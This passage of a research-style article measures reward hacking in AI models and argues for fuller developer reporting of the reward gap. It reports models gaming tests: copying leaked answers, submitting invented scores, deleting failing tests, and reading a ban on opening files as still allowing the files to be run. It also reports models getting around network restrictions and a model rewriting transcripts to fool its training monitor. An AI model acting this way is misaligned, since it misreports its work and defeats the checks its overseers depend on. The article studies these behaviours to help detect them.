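Model judges make mistakes, and held-out tests can't distinguish an exploit from a bug. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by planting exploits that software can detect. Models played text-based games with access to a simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution. In others, the source code had a bug that a player could use to win. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

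Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of runs were flagged for an exploit. Each run was three consecutive games, and a single exploit was enough to flag it, so between about 6% and 17% of individual games had an exploit.

A model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. OpenAI's o3 opened the hidden solution in 29.1% of runs but never read its opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read the instructions in 60%. In separate experiments, most models cheated more as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. When models kept their memory from game to game, they often played several games before their first exploit, but almost always used it again afterward.

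The Terminal-Bench version applies this method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and software records any access to those files. The researchers ran each model once per task under five sets of instructions.

| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid a possible information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
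|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Adding one sentence cut the cheating rate of most of these models from 23–45% to nearly zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the vaguest warning than with none, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 found a way around the strictest instruction. In one run, it reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but perhaps not running them.

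The first column may overstate how often models knowingly cheated. A README in the folder explains what the files are for, but the text that Roth and colleagues reproduce does not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

These rates count access to a file, whether or not it changed the score. Claude Opus 5 passed 93% of honest attempts in Zeng and colleagues' selection of terminal tasks. If it would have passed the same share of the tasks where it opened the planted files, even an exploit that always worked would have gained only 0.307 × 0.069, or about 0.02 per episode. The gain would be larger if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, and the five models together cheated more on harder tasks. But in runs with the vaguest warning, half the first exploits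 came in the first quarter of the run, often too early for the model to have tried the task and failed.

### Shortcuts in ordinary tool use

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks such as analyzing logs and speeding up programs. The tasks could be solved honestly, and the shortcuts came from common ways of setting up an evaluation. In one task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found the answers in a file the grader used and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine learning model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

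Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. The low rates are uncertain because the detection rules may have missed some exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of such runs, which is higher than the reported rates for eight of the 13 models.

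The benchmark's most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from two models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The difference is too large to be due to chance and shows that training after pretraining can greatly change how often a model exploits.

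Comparing V3 with R1-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the increase in cheating. Thaman notes that all of the later training differed between the two models. R1-Zero skipped the training that teaches a model to be a well-behaved assistant, so the gap may exist because V3 learned not to cheat. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without each stage. Even then, we couldn't tell from the cheating rates how much reward R1-Zero's exploits had earned in training.

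Thaman found the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, compared with 6.8–11.8% for its reasoning models. The Anthropic comparison is weaker. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as more focused on reasoning than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%), but Anthropic could have improved its environments or alignment training between the two.

An experiment by Thaman gives some evidence about reward. Restricting access to files and tightening the checks reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, but task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. An output counted as a success if it matched a hidden recomputation, so copying a leaked answer also counted. If models had depended on leaked answers for many of their passes, success should have fallen further. Invented results, by contrast, fail the recomputation but could earn full reward from a weaker grader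 in training.

Cheating inflated scores much more in a cybersecurity test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If this benchmark had been a training environment, the realized gap would have been at most about 0.15 per episode. Stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it for four models.

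### Rates in late 2026

The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for several models not featured on the tracker's front page.

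| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2–7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so even the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, could be small. The benchmark also covers more than tampering with a grader. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. In training, this would earn extra reward only if the grader checked the free space but not the damage.

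The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI concludes that the rate depends substantially on how a developer trains its model, including alignment training.

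### Why a falling rate can leave the gap unchanged

Claude Opus 5.5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is less than a third of Claude Opus 5's. One possible reason is that exploits earned less extra reward during the newer model's training, but a developer could get the same result without changing how much extra reward exploits earn.

Suppose two generations of a model go through reinforcement learning in the same environments, and exploits add 0.036 to the average reward both times. After the second run, the developer trains the model to stop cheating, and its exploit rate in tests falls from 10% to 1%. The realized gap is still 0.036, because the model had already earned that reward. If the developer mixes that training into the reinforcement learning instead, the model may exploit less during the run, which would lower the realized gap. The available gap stays the same either way, because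 the graders would still accept the exploits.

Some evidence suggests that low cheating rates partly reflect this kind of suppression. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new exploits, rates rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the models that started at zero are too small to be reliable individually, but they are consistent with alignment training having weakened the tendency to cheat without removing it. Low rates in finished models also don't imply that the training environments were sound. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments in spring 2026, for reasons that included reward hacking, even though its two newest models in Thaman's test had not cheated on the standard tasks.

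Other evidence suggests that changes in training incentives do affect the finished model's behavior. The DeepSeek comparison is consistent with this, and so is the finding that o3 grew more responsive to graders across checkpoints of a run without safety training. If reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit, then a model trained with repaired graders should learn to exploit less, and its rate of exploitation in tests should fall along with the gap.

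Sources also disagree about whether cheating rates are falling. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. The low rates on Gray Swan's benchmark don't refute this, since a model that rarely cheats there may cheat often on tasks that offer other ways to do it.

A lower rate of cheating in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of a smaller gap. Developers could get better evidence by running the same test on each generation before any alignment training. If that rate also fell, the cause might be more reliable graders or a model that can solve more tasks honestly, and either would reduce the extra reward that exploits can earn on the same tasks.

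## What developers have disclosed and what a full report would add

Developers could run that test on their own models. They also hold most of the data for a direct estimate of the gap, because their logs record the environment and reward of every episode. Some have published figures from real training runs, but nearly all of these are counts of environments or episodes, and estimating reward from them requires several assumptions.

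### Anthropic's production runs

Anthropic has been unusually open about exploits in its own training, especially that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of the model's reinforcement learning after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, a habit that had spread from environments that mentioned a reviewer to tasks that didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits.

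Three days of discarded training is weak evidence of how much reward the exploits earned. A developer might roll back training because exploits earned a lot of reward, or because a habit that earned little was spreading to other tasks. Developers also restart runs for reasons unrelated to exploits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, quotes an account of a faulty dataset in the training of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The data was meant to teach the model to admit bad behavior, but because of a bug it also taught the model to behave badly. Anthropic restarted training from a point before the error, although no grader had been exploited.

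By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. An automated review covered every environment, but a person had to decide on each flag, and problems turned up faster than staff could deal with them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix.

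That figure counts environments, including those whose only flaws were broken tasks or misconfiguration. When no honest attempt can pass a broken task, the gap is large if an exploit can pass it and zero if nothing can. The figure may also be too low, because Anthropic missed some flaws and its reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports its findings as shares of episodes. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behavior. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points in the run.

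The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of all training episodes. In about 0.01%, it succeeded and downloaded data from the internet that let it shortcut the task. The summarizing tool also flagged about 0.2% of episodes because the model had escalated its access after being blocked. For example, it reached a command line from a restricted graphical interface, or it recovered information that the task had deliberately hidden.

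Sampling error is a minor problem here. If Anthropic drew 300,000 episodes at random, 0.01% is about 30 episodes, and the true share is probably between 0.007% and 0.014%. A bigger problem is that these figures cover only two kinds of behavior. The system card also mentions that the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem, but it gives no rate for that. It also gives no separate rate for tasks where internet access would have helped, although it describes attempts to get around the restrictions as rare even there. If such tasks made up 1% of episodes, the model made such attempts in 5% of them.

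Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, describes the checks behind these figures. Before training, the company reviews environments for exploits and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. It fixed many problems this way, but it had not measured how well the review works and knew that some faulty environments had passed it.

Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic exploits. For about 90% of them, the monitor caught the exploit often enough that the company would have rated it a severe issue. This figure is a share of the tested exploits, not of the episodes that contain one, so it can't serve as the detection rate in the correction formula. A monitor could catch an exploit often enough to count toward the 90% and still miss many of the episodes in which a model uses it.

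The monitor did not reliably catch some exploits, including doing only the part of a task that the grader checks, finding tasks that offer "free points", and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it, all of which can pass for ordinary work. It also missed an exploit because inoculation prompting had described it as permissible.

In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of detected exploits to make them look less suspicious. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1–60%, but every exploit stayed above the severity threshold. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of exploits below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

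### Other developers

OpenAI's 2025 monitoring study did not report how much reward the two widespread exploits it described earned. OpenAI has also published reasoning in which a model, facing a test about falsifying a survey, tries to work out how to "maximize final reward". Such excerpts show that a model can think about its reward, but they do not show how often it does so or what it gains.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) acknowledges that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The more detailed figures quoted from Google's safety report on the model describe the small run with the misapplied penalty, not the production run. MiMo-V2.6's Chinese developers have described using an agent to search their environments for exploits, but this does not measure how much extra reward exploitation earned in training.

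Among these developers, only the Avalon-M1 team compared the rewards of episodes with and without an exploit, and it reported the comparison for one of 147 environments.

| Developer and run | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Three days discarded | Training time |
| Anthropic, production mix in April 2026 | Over 10% flagged | Environments with any of several problems |
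| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 0.05% with attempts to get around network restrictions, 0.01% with successful ones | Episodes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 0.2% flagged for escalating access | Episodes |
| Anthropic, training monitor | About 90% caught | Tested exploits |
| OpenAI, run described in 2025 | Two exploits in nearly every environment | Environments |
| Google, small separate run | Unmentioned share rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Exploits |
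| Avalon-M1 | 305 fixes in 114 repositories | Repairs to environment code |
| Avalon-M1, one environment | 0.58 with downloaded code, 0.05 without | Reward |

No developer appears to have published the reward gap for a whole production run. Readers can still use the published figures in the formulas from earlier sections if they treat the missing values as assumptions.

### A range for the available gap

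For a policy that exploits only after failing, the available gap is h(1 − p)q. Anthropic's flagged share is the only published figure for a production mix that comes close to h, the share of episodes in hackable environments. An estimate of the gap requires these assumptions:

- Exactly 10% of environments had a flag, although Anthropic's wording is "over 10%".
- Half of the flagged environments were hackable, and the review found every hackable one.
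- All environments supplied the same number of episodes.
- As in the earlier worked example, rewards were 0 or 1, the sincere pass rate p was 0.6, and exploits worked on a share q = 0.9 of failures.

Then h is 0.05 and the available gap is 0.018, the same as the earlier estimate for an ordinary run. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes all of them.

| Assumption | Lower case | Gap | Higher case | Gap |
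|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged environments that were hackable | 10% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.036 |
| Share of hackable environments that the review found | 100%, as before | 0.018 | 50% | 0.036 |
| How often hackable environments ran | A third as often as others | 0.006 | Three times as often | 0.049 |
| Sincere pass rate in hackable environments | 90% | 0.005 | 10% | 0.041 |
| Failures that an exploit could turn into passes | 20% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.020 |
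| All of these together | | 0.00007 | | 0.39 |

Changing one assumption at a time keeps the gap between about 0.004 and 0.05, while changing them all at once gives a range whose ends differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Both ends of that wider range are unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction, but Anthropic has published nothing that rules out values well outside the narrower range.

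Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing why it flagged each environment and how many episodes each one supplied, which it presumably has on record. This information would replace the assumptions in the first and third rows, which change the gap by factors of ten and eight. The sincere pass rate would take more work to determine, because some of the recorded passes may come from exploits.

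The 0.018 also describes the environments before repair, and Anthropic reinstated flagged environments only after fixing them. If the review found 80% of the hackable environments, another 1.25% of the mix was hackable but unflagged, and those environments would still contribute 0.0125 × 0.36, or 0.0045. If exploits still worked on a tenth of failures in the repaired environments, that would add 0.002. Under these assumptions, the freeze would have cut the available gap from 0.0225 to 0.0065, with most of the remainder coming from unflagged environments.

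### A range for the realized gap

The episode counts from Mythos Preview are relevant to the realized gap because they describe what the model did. If each of the 0.2% of episodes flagged for escalating access contained an exploit that raised the reward from 0 to 1, these exploits would have raised the average reward by 0.002. Each of the other rows below changes this case in one way, except the last, which combines the changes in the two rows before it.

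| Assumption | Realized gap |
|---|---|
| Every flagged episode turned a failure into a pass | 0.002 |
| Only one in five succeeded, as with the network restrictions | 0.0004 |
| Sincere attempts would have passed 60% of the time | 0.0008 |
| Half of the flags were false alarms | 0.001 |
| The tool caught only 20% of the episodes with escalated access | 0.01 |
| Other exploits were nine times as common and earned as much | 0.02 |
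| Both of the previous two | 0.10 |

The assumptions about false alarms and wasted exploits can only lower the gap, which is already small, so the assumptions about missed exploits matter much more. A gap of 0.10 would require exploits in at least a tenth of episodes. Researchers reading transcripts throughout the run would probably have noticed that, unless most of the exploits resembled ordinary work, like the ones the monitor missed in Anthropic's tests. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 would be easier to overlook, and Anthropic acknowledges that the run included other reward hacking but gives no rate for it.

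This estimate can be far below 0.018 without contradicting it, because a model may never find many of the available exploits and the 0.2% covers only one kind of behavior. The two figures also come from different sets of environments. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, so the monitored training took place before most or all of the freeze, while the flagged share describes the production mix during the freeze.

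As a rough check, the error rates of 2.3–10.5% in Rajan's re-scored coding data put the bound uP between about 0.01 and 0.05 for a model that passes half of its episodes. Those errors include honest mistakes as well as exploits, so the gap from exploits alone should be smaller, unless long training makes wrong passes more common.

A realized gap of roughly 0.001 to 0.02, averaged over a run with rewards between 0 and 1, would fit all of this evidence. The available gap is probably somewhat larger. The gap in a single environment can be much larger, as it was in Avalon-M1, and a reward without an upper limit could produce a much larger average.

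### What a full report would contain

A developer could replace most of these assumptions with a few measurements. One is the share of environments that are hackable, weighted by how many episodes each supplies. The report would have to state which attacker was used, how many attempts it made, and whether it saw the grader's code, since the share of environments Rajan found hackable more than doubled with a stronger attacker. The report should also include how often the same model passes honestly and how often exploits work on the tasks it fails.

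A full report should give the exploit rate at several stages of training, because an exploit can stay rare for most of a run and then spread quickly. Anthropic did something similar for a related behavior when it assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. It looked for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing a task. It found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. A flat exploit rate early in a run would be weak evidence that the environments don't reward the exploit if it is still rare.

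A report would also need to separate the episodes that shaped the final model from those the developer discarded. Exploits during the three days of training that Anthropic rolled back earned reward but did not affect the released model's weights.

A full report should give the monitor's detection rate per episode for each kind of exploit. According to Rogero, Thaman found explicit reasoning about the exploit in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, so a monitor that relied on such statements could miss the other 28%. Stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because Claude Mythos 5 had persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated.

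The report should also give the average reward on the same tasks with the exploit available and with it blocked, and the share of reward that remains after re-scoring.

The table shows what these entries might look like for a hypothetical run with pass/fail rewards.

| Measurement | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| Hackable share, attacker without the grader's code, three attempts | 6% of environments, supplying 8% of episodes |
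| Hackable share, same attacker with the code | 10% of environments, supplying 14% of episodes |
| Sincere pass rate in hackable environments | 50% |
| Failures that an exploit turns into passes | 60% without the code, 80% with it |
| Exploit rate in the first, middle and last third of training | 0.2%, 0.8% and 2.0% |
| Monitor's error rates | Catches 80% of exploits, flags 0.1% of sincere attempts |
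| Average reward on the tasks where the model exploited | 0.85 with the exploit, 0.25 with it blocked |
| Passes that survive stricter scoring | 97%, with an overall pass rate of 60% |

The exploit rates are already corrected for the monitor's errors. In the last third of training, the monitor flagged 1.7% of episodes, which gives a corrected rate of (0.017 − 0.001) / (0.80 − 0.001), or about 2.0%.

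An exploit in this run gains 0.60 on average. If that holds throughout training, the realized gap rises from 0.001 in the first third to 0.005 in the second and 0.012 in the last. Reporting only the run's average of 0.006 would leave out this tenfold increase.

The available gap is 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024 for the attacker without the code and 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.056 for the attacker with it. By the end of training, the model was therefore earning half of what the weaker attack showed was available. A developer could reasonably expect the gap to keep growing if training continued in the same environments.

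Re-scoring gives an independent upper limit on the realized gap. The stricter standard rejects 3% of the passes, or 1.8% of all episodes, so the gap is at most 0.018 if that standard catches every unearned pass. With an average exploit rate of 1% and an 85% pass rate for exploits, the exploits implied by the monitor account for about 0.0085 of this. The rest could be honest mistakes or exploits that the monitor missed. If people read a sample of those passes and found mostly honest mistakes, that would support the estimate of 0.006.

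The developer would also have to decide whether to count exploits that the prompt permits, as in inoculation prompting. The simplest solution is to report figures both with and without these episodes.

None of these figures would show directly whether exploits spread because of the reward they earn. Apollo Research's framework is meant for this kind of question, and some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already know the method because they co-authored it.

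### Who could check the figures

Outsiders can't reproduce measurements on private environments, so someone with access would have to check them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give independent assessors much more access.

METR's access at Anthropic changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. With this kind of access, reviewers can check whether an argument follows from the reported figures, but not whether the figures match the logs.

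About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but differed from Anthropic in thinking that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

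Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six METR staff have access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor at either company could measure the reward gap only if the agreed access included training logs and environments.

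With that access, an assessor could recalculate the average rewards from the logs and choose which episodes people read. In the hypothetical run, 1,000 random unflagged episodes should contain about two exploits. If the monitor caught 20% of exploits instead of 80%, the same number of correct flags would imply an exploit rate of 4%, and the sample would contain about 32 exploits. By reading 1,000 episodes, the assessor could therefore tell if the detection rate was badly overstated, but couldn't confirm the exact figure.

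The assessor could also use a different model to search for exploits in a random sample of environments. If the developer reports that 6% are hackable and the assessor finds exploits in 20 out of 100, the developer either used a weaker attacker or didn't search hard enough. Planting known exploits in a few environments without telling the monitoring team would test the whole process, including the people who decide which flags to dismiss.

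Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access to real systems and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe.

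### Objections to publishing

Companies treat details of their training as trade secrets, and some of these measurements could help competitors. Anthropic left material about its environment review out of its April risk update to protect intellectual property. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, because that evidence could accelerate other developers. Honest pass rates and the number of episodes per environment could be sensitive for the same reason.

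Publishing the gap itself would disclose much less. Readers can't tell from a figure such as 0.006 what the tasks are, how many there are, or how well the model performs on them. A developer could publish only the gap, the exploit rates and the monitor's errors, and let an assessor check the underlying values in private. If that were still too sensitive, the assessor could state whether the gap was below 0.001, between 0.001 and 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.1, or higher. Even this would be a large improvement, because the present range is so wide. Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit what a report contains, but not a strong reason to publish no estimate.

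Inconsistent definitions are a more serious problem, even within one company. In April, Anthropic reported that an error had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning during training in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small group of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives 5.1% for the same model. The later figure covers episodes that Anthropic trained on, so the two may differ because some affected episodes were never used, but the company may also have revised its estimate. Comparing the 8% with the 2.7% that the same report gives for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would overstate the improvement.

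Comparing companies would be harder still. One may score tasks as pass or fail while another gives partial credit, so a gap of 0.02 could mean different things. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of rewards would make the two more comparable, although it wouldn't account for how each company's algorithm uses rewards. Developers could also run their attackers on the same public tasks to show how thorough each search was. Even then, a ranking of companies would be unreliable. A series of reports from one company, using the same attacker and definitions, would be much easier to interpret. When the company switches to a stronger attacker, it could run both the old and new ones once to show how much of the change in the gap comes from the search.

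Publication could also reward developers for looking less carefully. Anthropic had to report problems in over 10% of its environments because it searched for them, and a company that never searches would have nothing to report. If customers or regulators treated a low number as a sign of safety, developers would have a reason to use weak attackers, set a high threshold for flags, or dismiss doubtful cases. The dismissed flags at Anthropic show that undercounting can happen without this incentive.

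A report can reduce the incentive to search less by stating how many environments the developer attacked, how many attempts it made, and how many flags reviewers dismissed. The share of planted exploits that the search found is especially useful, because searching less lowers it. A developer that reports that 1% of its environments are hackable but found only 30% of the planted exploits has weaker evidence of sound environments than one that reports 6% and found 95%. If the planted exploits were as hard to find as the real ones, the true shares would be about 3.3% and 6.3%. Real exploits may be harder to find, so an assessor should choose the planted ones and change them for each report.
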